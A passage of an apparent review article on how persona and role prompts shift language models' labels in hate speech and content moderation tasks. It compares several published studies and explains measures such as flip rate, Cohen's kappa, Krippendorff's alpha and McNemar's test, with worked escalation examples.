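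Counting only the answers that contained a letter gives a different result, with 57% correct for the control, 25% for alcohol and between 40% and 48% for the other three drugs. So missing letters account for much of the fall in accuracy, but apparently not all of it. This comparison is rough, because the questions that got an answer may have been easier under one persona than another. The experiment is also small, uses a single wording for each persona and doesn't involve sensitive content. Doudkin limited answers to 300 tokens, or pieces of words, which may have cut some off. Still, the experiment shows that one sentence can disrupt the output format in a way that looks like a loss of ability.

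Researchers often exclude invalid answers, as Oh and Demberg did, even though they considered "I cannot choose between the two cases" a good response in principle. In a classifier for sensitive messages, excluding refusals could remove the most serious messages from the comparison, since the models in Zhu and colleagues' study refused most often over graphic violence. The tester should record three outcomes ("yes", "no" and no valid label) and find out what the deployed system does with the third. A refusal works like an escalation if the system sends such messages to a person, but like a "no" if it discards them.

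### A large test with thirty control paraphrases

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025), Luz de Araujo and Roth tested 162 personas in twelve categories by putting "You are a" and the persona before each task. The personas included professions, religions, ideologies, nationalities, health conditions and political figures, from "nurse" and "gay person" to Adolf Hitler.

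The researchers compared these personas with two baselines. In the empty condition, the prompt had no persona. In the control condition, the persona was "helpful assistant" or one of 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4, such as "supportive aide" and "fruitful facilitator". Because these thirty personas meant roughly the same thing, the researchers assumed that any differences among their results would come from wording.

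Seven models took part: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Mistral, Zephyr and two sizes of Gemma. Each answered questions from five datasets.

| Dataset | Task |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite common misconceptions |
| MMLU | About 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects |
| BBQ | About 58,000 questions that can reveal social stereotypes |
| Attitude questionnaires | Rating agreement with statements on matters such as hate speech, empathy and altruism |
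| Toxicity ratings | Rating 626 tweets from 1 to 5 for offensiveness and for racism |

To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on only part of MMLU and BBQ. They took one answer per prompt and had the model always choose the most likely next word. They collected about 90 million answers in total.

For every model and dataset, results varied more across personas than across the control paraphrases. The paraphrases mostly gave results close to those of the empty condition. The largest gap between personas was on TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over the three datasets with correct answers, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4.

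These ranges somewhat exaggerate the contrast with the controls, because a range tends to widen as more prompts are tested, and there were 162 personas but only thirty controls. However, Luz de Araujo and Roth also compared the variance of the attitude scores, which does not grow with the number of prompts, and the personas varied more there too. The controls may also overstate the effect of wording alone, because they were not perfect paraphrases. A "dependable underling" and an "invaluable go-to person" differ in status as well as in wording. This slightly strengthens the finding that personas varied more.

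The toxicity task is the closest to judging sensitive content. Personas changed the ratings significantly in every model, again by more than the control paraphrases did. GPT-3.5 rated the tweets as much less offensive and racist with the "comedian" persona than with any other. With its thirty control personas, it rated the tweets as more racist than it did with no persona, and its ratings agreed less with human ratings. A test therefore needs both baselines, because a difference between a counsellor and no role at all might be one that "helpful assistant" would also have caused.

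The questionnaire results are a good reason not to rely on statistical significance alone. For each combination of seven models and seven attitudes, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested whether scores differed among personas and among control paraphrases of "helpful assistant". The personas differed significantly in 44 of the 49 cases, but the paraphrases also did in 35. The differences among paraphrases were usually smaller.

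Refusal rates varied even between personas with nearly the same meaning. The larger Gemma model refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse when given the persona "homosexual person" as when given "gay person". Testing only one of these wordings would have led to the wrong conclusion about the group.

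The study paraphrased only "helpful assistant" and gave each of the 162 personas a single wording. It can therefore show that personas as a set change the output more than rewording does, but it cannot separate the effect of the nurse role from the effect of the word "nurse". It tested no explicitly care-oriented role, though "nurse" and "psychologist" may imply one, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's narrow range may mean that stronger models vary less, at least on questions with correct answers.

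### Replacing an emotional instruction with a neutral one

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, tested wording closer to a care-oriented role. They had five models answer a standard questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 invented women who differed in age, race, education, religion and reproductive history. They prompted each model to answer as a "thoughtful, emotionally aware woman" with the given attributes. The researchers suspected that this phrase might itself bring out a therapeutic style, so they repeated some comparisons with a neutral instruction to answer the survey using the profile provided.

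One comparison used scores for worry about other people's judgement, out of a maximum of 3. The table shows how much higher the models scored Black personas than White ones.

| Model | Emotionally aware instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| OSS-20B | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.00 |

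The racial difference hardly changed with the instruction for the two GPT models. Under the neutral instruction, it nearly doubled for OSS-20B and disappeared for Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was not distinguishable from zero under either instruction. A researcher who had tested only Llama-3.1-70B with the original instruction would have reported a racial difference that disappeared under the neutral one. The other patterns also mostly kept the same direction under both instructions. One exception was GPT-5.4-mini, which gave college graduates lower isolation scores than people with some college education under the original instruction, but higher scores under the neutral one.

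Sharma and colleagues changed the profiles at the same time as the instruction, so some of the changes in the size of the group differences may come from the profiles rather than the emotional wording. The original analysis used all 627 women, while the repeat used pairs of profiles that differed in only one attribute. The figures are also differences between groups under the same instruction, so they would not change if "emotionally aware" raised every woman's score by half a point. A test of the instruction itself would keep the profiles fixed and compare each woman's score under both instructions.

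The researchers reported refusals separately. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once for 107 of the 627 personas, and more often for teenagers, very religious women and women who had not finished high school. Dropping those refusals would have removed many of the personas most relevant to the questionnaire.

### Whether people are as sensitive to instructions

The wording of a question also affects human annotators' answers. If small changes to the instructions shifted people's labels as much as models' labels, one could argue that models' sensitivity to wording reflects the ambiguity of the task. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested whether the shifts were similar by making the same instruction changes for people and five open models.

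The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine variations, including synonyms, typing errors, reordered labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score and the sentence "Be careful with your answer." Ten people labelled each text under each instruction, and no one saw more than one instruction per task. The models gave 100 answers for each text and instruction. Li and colleagues then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers under each variation differed from the distribution under the base instruction. The measure is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

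The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but this does not necessarily mean that people are more sensitive. Li and colleagues give the small size of the human groups as the likely reason. Two groups of ten people will rarely split in exactly the same way, even when they read identical instructions, whereas two sets of 100 answers from a model are usually much alike. Merely changing the conjunction in the list of labels produced a divergence of just over 0.3 for people and at most 0.10 for models, which supports this explanation. Giving the base instruction to a second group of ten people would have measured this noise directly, as a control paraphrase does for a model.

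Divergence varied more from one instruction to another for models than for people. For people, it stayed close to 0.32 whichever instruction they read, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for models. Some changes hardly affected the models, while others affected them a lot. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels, for example, gave divergences from 0.18 to 0.48 in the five models.

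People's answers also showed statistically significant changes for eight of the eighteen variations, mostly those that altered the labels, added definitions or asked for confidence. The instruction "Be careful with your answer" significantly changed people's emotion labels but hardly affected the models. A model's reaction to an instruction about care is therefore a poor guide to how a person would react to it.

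Wording noise in a model is still a problem despite this comparison. People's labels vary mainly because people differ, and a moderation team can see this by asking several of them. A model's labels can also vary because a developer listed the options in a different order, which nobody would notice without a test. Li and colleagues did not vary roles, so it is unknown whether telling human annotators to act as trauma-informed counsellors would change their labels as much as it changes a model's. They also discarded answers their software could not read, and dropped any text for which a model failed to give 100 usable answers in 500 attempts.

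### Measuring the change in 400 messages

Suppose a test measures how much a role changes a model's decisions. The model reads 400 messages twice, once with a neutral role and once with a trauma-informed role. Each time, it decides whether to escalate each message to a person, and it always gives a valid answer.

| | Trauma-informed: escalate | Trauma-informed: do not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
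| Neutral: escalate | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Neutral: do not escalate | 38 | 262 | 300 |
| Total | 128 | 272 | 400 |

N is the number of messages, X is the number escalated only under the neutral role (10), and Y is the number escalated only under the trauma-informed role (38).

**Flip rate** is the share of messages whose label changes:

flip rate = (X + Y) / N = 48 / 400 = 12%

The flip rate does not show the direction of the changes. If X and Y were both 24, the flip rate would still be 12%. It also leaves out changes in the model's scores that do not cross the boundary.

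**Net shift** is the change in the share of messages that the model escalates:

net shift = (Y − X) / N = 28 / 400 = 7 percentage points

The escalation rate rises from 25% to 32%. This is the most useful figure for a team that has to read the escalated messages, because it means 28% more work. But flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 24 decisions flipped each way, the rate would not change, even though the model had changed its decision on 48 people.

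**Cohen's kappa** measures how often two sets of labels agree, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 352 out of 400 or 0.88. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the two prompts' labels would match if they were assigned at random at each prompt's escalation rate. The labels would agree on escalating 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08 of the messages and on leaving 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51, so p_e = 0.59. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.59) / 0.41, or about 0.71.

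Kappa doesn't show the direction of a change either, because swapping the 10 and the 38 leaves it the same. It is also hard to interpret when a label is rare, as with suicide risk and other problems that appear in a small fraction of messages. Suppose both prompts escalate the same 4 messages out of 400, and each also escalates 4 that the other does not. Their labels match on 98% of the messages, but kappa is only 0.49.

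**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here 0.12. D_e is the disagreement one would expect after pooling the labels from both prompts and reassigning them at random. Of the 800 labels, 228 are "escalate", so D_e = 2 × 228 × 572 / (800 × 799), or about 0.41. Alpha is about 0.71, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of prompts, with missing answers and with ordered scales such as ratings from 1 to 5. A tester can treat ten paraphrases of a role as ten annotators and calculate one figure for their agreement, but that figure can hide the fact that nine paraphrases agree and one differs. Like kappa, alpha works poorly with rare labels and doesn't show the direction of a change.

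**Score difference** needs access to the model's scores. As before, let d(i) be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" on message i. Then

score difference(i) = d_role(i) − d_neutral(i)

The average over all messages is b in the earlier formula, and the standard deviation summarises the item-specific changes e(i). The measure detects changes far too small to flip a label, so it can make a role look important when the role changes no decisions. In models that reason before answering, the score just before the answer depends on the reasoning in that run, so the tester has to average over several runs. Many commercial models do not provide scores. The nearest substitute is the share of "yes" answers in repeated runs.

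**McNemar's test** asks whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If the role had no overall direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The statistic is

(Y − X)² / (X + Y) = 28² / 48 ≈ 16.3

By chance, values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 16.3 about once in 20,000 tests. With fewer than about 25 flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Cochran's Q, which Luz de Araujo and Roth used, extends the test to more than two prompts.

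McNemar's test detects no difference when flips in both directions balance, however many there are. It also doesn't measure the size of a change. In a test of 100,000 messages, 600 flips one way and 500 the other would produce a statistic of 9.1, although the escalation rate would have changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

**Bootstrap intervals** show how much a result depends on which messages happened to be in the test. A program draws 400 messages at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping each message's two labels together. It calculates the flip rate or any other measure for this set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In this example, the interval would run from about 9% to 15% for the flip rate and from about 4 to 10 points for the net shift.

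The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of messages. If the 400 messages came from an unusual source, every resample will be unusual in the same way. If the test used one wording for each role, resampling the messages cannot show how the results would differ with another wording. If it used several, the program should resample the wordings too.

These measures don't show whether the 38 additional escalations were right. Precision and recall assess that by comparing the model's labels with human ones.

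### Subtracting the effect of wording

Suppose the tester also ran a second wording of the neutral role, and its labels differed from those of the first on 20 messages, or 5%. Changing the role flipped 12% of the labels, about 7 points more than rewording the neutral role did. If the two sets of flips are unrelated, a 95% interval for this excess runs from about 3 to 11 points. The interval is narrower if the same borderline messages tend to flip in both comparisons.

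The excess flips and the net shift are both 7 points by coincidence. A role that flipped equal numbers of labels in both directions could have 7 points of excess flips and no net shift.

The trauma-informed role has wording noise of its own, which is why it needs paraphrases as well. If two wordings of it differed on 9% of the messages, the average noise for the two roles would be 7% and the excess would fall to 5 points. In general,

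excess = flip rate between roles − average flip rate within roles

Each flip rate here is an average over pairs of wordings. For one message, let p be the chance that a neutral wording leads to escalation and q the chance that a trauma-informed wording does. Two wordings from different roles disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), two neutral wordings with probability 2p(1 − p), and two trauma-informed wordings with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two probabilities from the first leaves (p − q)². The excess is the average of this square over all the messages.

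So an excess of 7 points could mean that the role flips the judgement on 28 of 400 messages (7%) under every wording, or that it moves the chance of escalation by 50 percentage points for 112 of them (28%). With several wordings of each role, the tester can check individual messages to see which is closer to the truth.

Without the second neutral wording, the tester would probably report that the trauma-informed role changed one label in eight, and cite a McNemar statistic of 16.3 as proof. The statistic is correct, but it compares two particular prompts, which isn't enough to support a claim about two roles.

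The error can also produce a false finding, which is worse than an inflated flip rate. Suppose that 16 of the 20 messages on which the neutral wordings differ were escalated only under the first, and 4 only under the second. McNemar's statistic is then 7.2, and a value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even though the two prompts mean the same thing. If the second wording had contained the word "empathetic", the tester might have concluded that empathy makes the model less willing to escalate. The choice of baseline would also have changed the main result. The second neutral wording escalates 88 messages, or 22%, so the trauma-informed role would appear to raise the escalation rate by 10 points instead of 7.

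## Reading changes in labels

Yuan and colleagues found that switching a model from one personality type to another changed its answer on 63% of posts. Yang and colleagues found that two of their three models gave much the same labels under most personas. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, found that hundreds of political personas barely changed overall accuracy. All three studies tested hate speech detection, but much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in the texts the models labelled and the measures the researchers reported.

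### Sixteen personality types

The Myers–Briggs system sorts people by four either-or traits and names each type with one letter per trait: extraverted (E) or introverted (I), intuitive (N) or sensing (S), feeling (F) or thinking (T), and perceiving (P) or judging (J). Yuan and colleagues turned each of the sixteen types into a persona with a nickname and a one-line description. For example, ENFP is "The Campaigner", who is enthusiastic, imaginative and warm, and ESFP is "The Entertainer", who is spontaneous, playful and sociable. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) then labelled each post as hate speech or not.

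The researchers used 365 posts from the CREHate dataset, all of them hateful. The only possible error was therefore to miss hate speech, and a model that labelled every post hateful would have scored perfectly. Ministral-8B's error rate, which often reached 70% or more, is the share of hateful posts it missed.

Most of the 20,620 posts from the Davidson dataset are offensive but not hateful, and the rest are hateful, so a model that answers "yes" to everything gets most of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had fairly low error rates on CREHate and very high ones on Davidson, while Ministral did badly on CREHate and comparatively well on Davidson. The two models may understand the posts equally well, with Llama more inclined to answer "yes" and Ministral more inclined to answer "no". Similarly, the thinking and judging personas had the lowest error rates on CREHate in some models, but they may only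 have made those models more likely to answer "yes".

With Qwen2.5-7B, ENFP and ESFP disagreed on 63% of the Davidson posts, more than any other pair. The two types differ only in whether they are intuitive or sensing. INTJ and ISTJ differ in the same trait but disagreed on only 8% of posts, so that trait alone can't explain the 63%. Something else in the ENFP and ESFP descriptions, or in how the trait combines with the others, must have mattered more.

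Most of the difference between ENFP and ESFP looks like a uniform shift. Under ESFP, the model scored "yes" higher than "no" on every post, so it answered "yes" to all 20,620. Under ENFP, it answered "no" to 63% of them. Every disagreement was therefore a change from "yes" under ESFP to "no" under ENFP, and the net shift of 63 percentage points equals the flip rate. Flips that depended on the content of particular posts would normally go in both directions.

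The scores also support this. Under ENFP, the score differences were centred around zero, leaning slightly negative, so the average must have fallen by about its ESFP value. This means b in the earlier formula is large. Whether e(i) is small depends on whether the posts that kept their "yes" under ENFP were the ones with the highest scores under ESFP. If they were, someone could reproduce ENFP's labels by keeping the ESFP prompt and raising the cut-off until only 37% of posts passed. Yuan and colleagues show the two distributions separately, so we can't tell whether the same posts ranked highest under both prompts.

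Neither persona is much use as a moderator here. The ESFP persona labelled every offensive post as hate speech, so its labels don't distinguish merely offensive posts from hateful ones.

### Doubts about the personality study

Myers–Briggs has a weak scientific basis, but this matters less for the models than for the human survey. A model receives a nickname and a sentence, which can change its output whether or not the type exists in people. The weak basis still matters for interpreting the results, because a large effect from the ENFP prompt is not evidence about intuitive or feeling people.

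A more serious problem is that the study used only one wording for each persona and included no prompt without a persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth, by contrast, tested thirty paraphrases of "helpful assistant". The 63% could come from the word "Campaigner", the word "warm", or a quirk of the sentence that a rewording would remove.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of single traits also can't separate the effect of thinking versus feeling from that of judging versus perceiving. The four feeling personas (INFP, ENFP, ISFP and ESFP) are the same four as the perceiving personas, and all four thinking personas are judging types. They report that thinking personas gave higher scores to "yes" than feeling personas in all four models, and that judging personas usually gave higher scores than perceiving ones. These comparisons use only the score for "yes", although the label depends on the difference between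 "yes" and "no".

The human survey had the opposite result, since the types that most often answered "hate speech" were all feeling types. If both findings hold, a personality prompt doesn't make a model judge as people of that type do. The researchers go further and conclude that personas sway models much more than personality sways people. That may be right, but the survey compared averages for groups of people, which smooth out individual differences. The model also judged a different and much larger set of posts, with one prompt per type.

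Some descriptions contain words that a developer might put in a care-oriented role, such as "warm" for ENFP and "empathetic" for INFP and ISFJ. The warm ENFP persona made Qwen2.5-7B much less likely to flag a post than the fun-loving ESFP persona did. Each persona had only one wording, so this result does little more than give a reason to test the word "warm".

### Twenty-one demographic personas

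Yang and colleagues used larger models and a longer persona prompt. They asked the models to classify 500 HateXplain posts as normal, offensive or hate speech under 21 personas. Each persona had a single attribute, such as "right-wing" or "not lonely", describing its age, gender, education, race, religion, political view or loneliness.

The table shows how closely personas in the same group agreed on labels. The first figure is Krippendorff's alpha, and the figure in brackets is the share of posts that at least two personas in the group labelled differently.

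| Group | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (3 personas) | 0.86 (18%) | 0.87 (18%) | 0.61 (46%) |
| Loneliness (2) | 0.86 (14%) | 0.89 (13%) | 0.54 (37%) |
| Religion (5) | 0.86 (30%) | 0.83 (36%) | 0.63 (59%) |
| Education (3) | 0.85 (23%) | 0.84 (24%) | 0.52 (51%) |
| Race (3) | 0.84 (24%) | 0.83 (27%) | 0.64 (46%) |
| Gender (2) | 0.85 (15%) | 0.84 (17%) | 0.66 (28%) |
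| Political view (3) | 0.81 (26%) | 0.57 (50%) | 0.52 (56%) |

GPT-OSS's labels changed on 14% to 30% of posts despite an alpha of 0.86, which would suggest near-perfect agreement. The researchers treated the labels as an ordered scale, so alpha counts "normal" against "offensive" as a smaller disagreement than "normal" against "hate speech". The share of posts with changed labels is also affected by the number of personas, because five religious personas have more chances to disagree than three age personas. This probably explains why GPT-OSS's bracketed figure is higher for religion than for age (30% against 18%) although the two alphas are equal.

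Qwen3 changed its labels far more than the other two models. Some of this may be sampling noise, because all three models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness in each answer. The published agreement figures don't separate this noise from the effect of the persona, so a model that varies more from run to run would also look more sensitive to personas.

Mistral's labels were stable in every group except political view. The next table shows the share of posts given each label under the three political personas. For comparison, the human annotators labelled 25% of the posts hate speech, 15% offensive and 60% normal.

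| Model and persona | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, left-wing | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS, centrist | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS, right-wing | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral, left-wing | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Mistral, centrist | 24% | 57% | 18% |
| Mistral, right-wing | 32% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen3, left-wing | 30% | 56% | 13% |
| Qwen3, centrist | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen3, right-wing | 24% | 51% | 25% |

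Changing Mistral's persona from left-wing to centrist more than halved the share of posts it called hate speech, to 24%. This is close to the annotators' 25%, but it doesn't show that the centrist persona is accurate. The model called only 18% of posts normal with this persona, and it could have reached a similar hate speech total while picking the wrong posts.

### Over-flagging

Over-flagging means giving a text a more severe label than the reference label. The table's figures imply a minimum rate. Under the left-wing persona, Mistral labelled 12% of posts normal, while the annotators labelled 60% normal. Mistral must therefore have over-flagged at least 48% of all posts, which is four-fifths of those the annotators labelled normal. Under the right-wing persona, the minimum is about two-thirds of the posts the annotators labelled normal.

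All three models also over-flagged with the baseline prompt, but in different ways. GPT-OSS labelled more than half of the offensive posts as hate speech under almost every persona. Qwen3 did this least often, but it labelled many normal posts as offensive.

The personas that performed best, such as "male", "white", "atheist", "not lonely" and "right-wing", also over-flagged less. When a model is too severe, anything that makes it more lenient brings it closer to the reference labels, whether or not it understands the posts any better. Mistral's results fit this explanation. Its three best personas (atheist, white and not lonely) were the same on the full set, on posts about race and on posts about religion. If the personas had contributed knowledge about particular groups, different personas would probably have done best on different kinds of post. On a dataset where the model misses a lot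 of hate speech, as Ministral did on CREHate, the same leniency would make those personas look worse.

Personas improved classification of hate speech, as the abstract of Yang and colleagues' paper says, but mainly for Mistral and on one measure. The measure was mean absolute error, the average number of steps between the model's label and the reference label on the three-step scale. Mistral's error fell from 0.72 with the baseline to 0.55 with its best persona, and 11 of the 21 personas reduced it significantly. GPT-OSS stayed closer to its baseline. Sixteen personas made Qwen3 significantly worse, and none clearly helped it. Its best persona, "not lonely", only matched the baseline error of 0.59.

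Even Mistral's improvement comes partly from smaller mistakes. If the baseline labels a normal post hate speech, the error is two steps. A persona that changes the label to "offensive" halves the error, but the label is still wrong. Macro F1 counts both labels as wrong. Averaged over all the personas, it hardly changed for Mistral (45.6 to 45.9) or GPT-OSS (48.8 to 48.4), and fell for Qwen3 from 50.9 to 43.8.

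Qwen3's results also show why the direction of errors needs a separate check. Average signed error counts over-flagging as positive and under-flagging as negative. Under some personas, Qwen3's signed error fell below the baseline while its absolute error rose, so the model must have started giving some posts labels that were too mild. The signed error alone would have suggested that these personas helped by reducing over-flagging.

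Comparing a persona with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the persona's trait, a problem that comparisons among personas don't share. The persona prompt told the model to step into the shoes of a real person and asked how the trait might affect that person's "thoughts, emotions, sensitivities, and judgments". The baseline prompt left out this passage as well as the trait. A prompt that asked the model to imagine an unspecified person would show how much of the change came from the passage.

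### Possible causes of over-flagging

Yang and colleagues attribute the over-flagging to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, but they didn't compare models with and without it. The work they cite found a tendency towards neutral labels rather than over-flagging. In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) had GPT-3.5 label posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. When they checked the results with subject experts, they moved many posts from "neutral" to "pro-Russian". They then gave the same prompt to four open models and concluded that models with stronger safeguards against stereotypes tended more towards neutral labels.

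Safety training could explain both findings if it teaches models to choose whichever label seems less risky. "Neutral" is the cautious answer about a war, and "hate speech" may be the cautious answer about an insult. But this explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the four models come from different developers and differ in much more than their safeguards.

The prompts may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues listed the three labels without defining them, so each model had to apply its own threshold for "offensive". Adding definitions to the baseline prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation, and developers should try it before a persona.

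Some of the reference labels are debatable too. One post says that white South Africans manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes, and its human label is "hate speech". GPT-OSS labelled the post "hate speech" under the persona with higher education, "offensive" under the personas with no formal education and with left-wing views, and "normal" under the persona with right-wing views. "Normal" is the worst of these answers under the scoring, although many readers would probably choose it.

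### Political personas and level accuracy

Civelli and colleagues began with 200,000 computer-generated personas, or descriptions of people. Six models answered a 62-statement political questionnaire as each persona. Their answers placed the personas on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. The models then classified content using only the most extreme personas. For general hate speech, the researchers chose 100 personas for each model from each corner of the map formed by the two scales. For posts attacking political groups, they chose the 200 furthest left and the 200 furthest right.

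Many of the descriptions hardly mention politics. One libertarian-left example is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. A description's position on the map therefore reflects what a model associates with it, which may have little to do with how such people think.

The three text models labelled 10,000 posts from a hate speech dataset. Adding personas raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by about one point or less in two of the three models that labelled memes. The third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 64% to 57% accuracy, and with personas it labelled only 3% to 6% of memes as hateful. This drop is large, although the paper describes the shifts as negligible.

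Accuracy can stay the same while the kind of error changes. The table compares two corners of the map for Llama-3.1-70B. The counts are approximate, reconstructed from the paper's average precision, recall and flagging rates.

| Per 10,000 posts | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 1,610 | 1,820 |
| Hateful posts missed | 570 | 360 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |
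| Accuracy | 79% | 78% |

The libertarian-left personas missed over a third fewer hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 300 more harmless ones, and a moderation team would notice both changes. Accuracy differs by only one point because it counts both kinds of error together, and the fall in missed posts largely offsets the rise in false flags.

Errors can also move from one group to another. For this part of the study, Civelli and colleagues used 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, all labelled as hateful in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of these posts that each model called hate speech, for two of the seven target groups.

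| Model | Attacks on left-wingers: left persona | Attacks on left-wingers: right persona | Attacks on right-wingers: left persona | Attacks on right-wingers: right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.4 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.2 | 41.4 | 63.1 | 75.9 |

The small Llama model flagged more posts under left-wing personas, whichever side the posts attacked, so its change was close to uniform. In the two larger models, personas were more sensitive to attacks on their own side than the opposing personas were. No single cut-off can undo that difference, because posts attacking one side need a lower cut-off and posts attacking the other need a higher one.

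Now suppose that a company tests Llama-3.1-70B on 80 attacks on left-wingers and 120 attacks on right-wingers, and that the rates above hold.

| | Left persona | Right persona |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks on left-wingers (of 80) | 31 | 47 |
| Missed attacks on right-wingers (of 120) | 44 | 29 |
| All missed | 75 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% |

Switching to the right-wing persona leaves overall accuracy unchanged, but the model misses about 50% more attacks on left-wingers and catches more attacks on right-wingers. This change appears only in separate results for each target group. Recall does not reveal it, because every post in this set is hateful and recall therefore equals accuracy.

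The classification prompt required some of the change in labels. Under its instructions, the model's entire analysis had to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview" and sensitivity to hateful content. A model that predicts a partisan's bias under this prompt is following instructions. "You are a content moderator" includes no such requirement, and its effects may be much smaller.

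The study's clear advantage over the personality study is that each political position had at least 100 different descriptions, so an odd word in one of them could not produce the average for the whole group. Civelli and colleagues also found that personas from the same corner agreed with each other more than with personas from other corners. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average kappa on general hate speech was 0.88 within corners and 0.84 between them. This difference is highly statistically significant, but even a trivial difference would be with the 79,800 pairs that 400 personas form. The gap was wider on the political posts, where the average kappa was 0.58 within corners and 0.41 between them.

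### Comparing the three studies

Flip rates make the results easier to compare. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B below are estimates from the published agreement scores.

| Personas compared | Model | Posts | Labels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFP and ESFP | Qwen2.5-7B | Davidson: hateful or offensive | 63% |
| INTJ and ISTJ | Qwen2.5-7B | Davidson: hateful or offensive | 8% |
| Male and female | Qwen3-32B | HateXplain: mostly normal | 28% |
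| Male and female | GPT-OSS-120B | HateXplain: mostly normal | 15% |
| Authoritarian right and libertarian left | Llama-3.1-70B | General hate speech | About 9% |
| Far left and far right | Llama-3.1-70B | Attacks on political groups | About 29% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the variation in how many labels change. With a similar prompt, Llama-3.1-70B changed roughly three times as many labels on attacks on political groups as on general hate speech. The personas differed somewhat between the two tests, but the political posts also seem much closer to the boundary between hateful and not hateful, since the model called only about half to two-thirds of them hateful. Yuan and colleagues left out normal posts, so every Davidson post in their test was at least offensive, and a modest change in the model's threshold could flip thousands of labels.

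How researchers summarise their results also affects how large the effects look. The 63% figure is the largest disagreement among the 120 possible pairs of sixteen personas, in one model, on the dataset where the models disagreed most with the human labels. Civelli and colleagues' accuracy figures are averages over hundreds of personas, which hide individual extremes. Averaging over the sixteen personality types would have made the first effect look smaller, and reporting the most extreme pair of political personas would have made the second look larger.

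Model size doesn't fully explain why some models' labels are more stable than others'. The model with the 63% flip rate is small, and GPT-OSS, the largest model with a published size, was among the most stable. But Llama-3.1-8B is as small as the model with the 63% flip rate, and its average kappa between political corners was 0.83 on general hate speech. Qwen3-32B was far less stable than GPT-OSS on the same posts and prompts. Size may also affect how labels change, since the smaller Llama model's labels shifted uniformly on political posts while the larger one's shifted along partisan lines, but this evidence comes from one pair of models in the same family.

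Stronger personas don't consistently produce larger effects either. Yuan and colleagues used a short description and found the largest effect, while Yang and colleagues told models to immerse themselves fully in the character and found a small effect in GPT-OSS. The output format may matter more. The personality study required an immediate "yes" or "no", whereas Yang and colleagues' models reasoned before answering. Nobody has varied the strength of the persona and the output format separately on the same posts.

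### Tests from 2026

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), the most recent closely related study, tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including the recent Ministral 3 and OLMo 3. The models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales, with and without a demographic profile of the person whose judgement they were supposed to give. In models trained to follow instructions, the profiles again had little effect on average, but for individual groups they moved the ratings closer to those of some real annotators and further from those of others, most strongly on offensiveness.

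One example shows how much a persona can change a single judgement. A Reddit comment mocked politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Without a profile, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a 52% probability to the second most severe rating. When told to judge as a woman, it gave 84% to "not offensive at all". Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose the mildest rating, one the middle and one the most severe. Four men gave it only middling ratings. The two groups had the same average, so comparing averages would also have missed the difference between the human raters.

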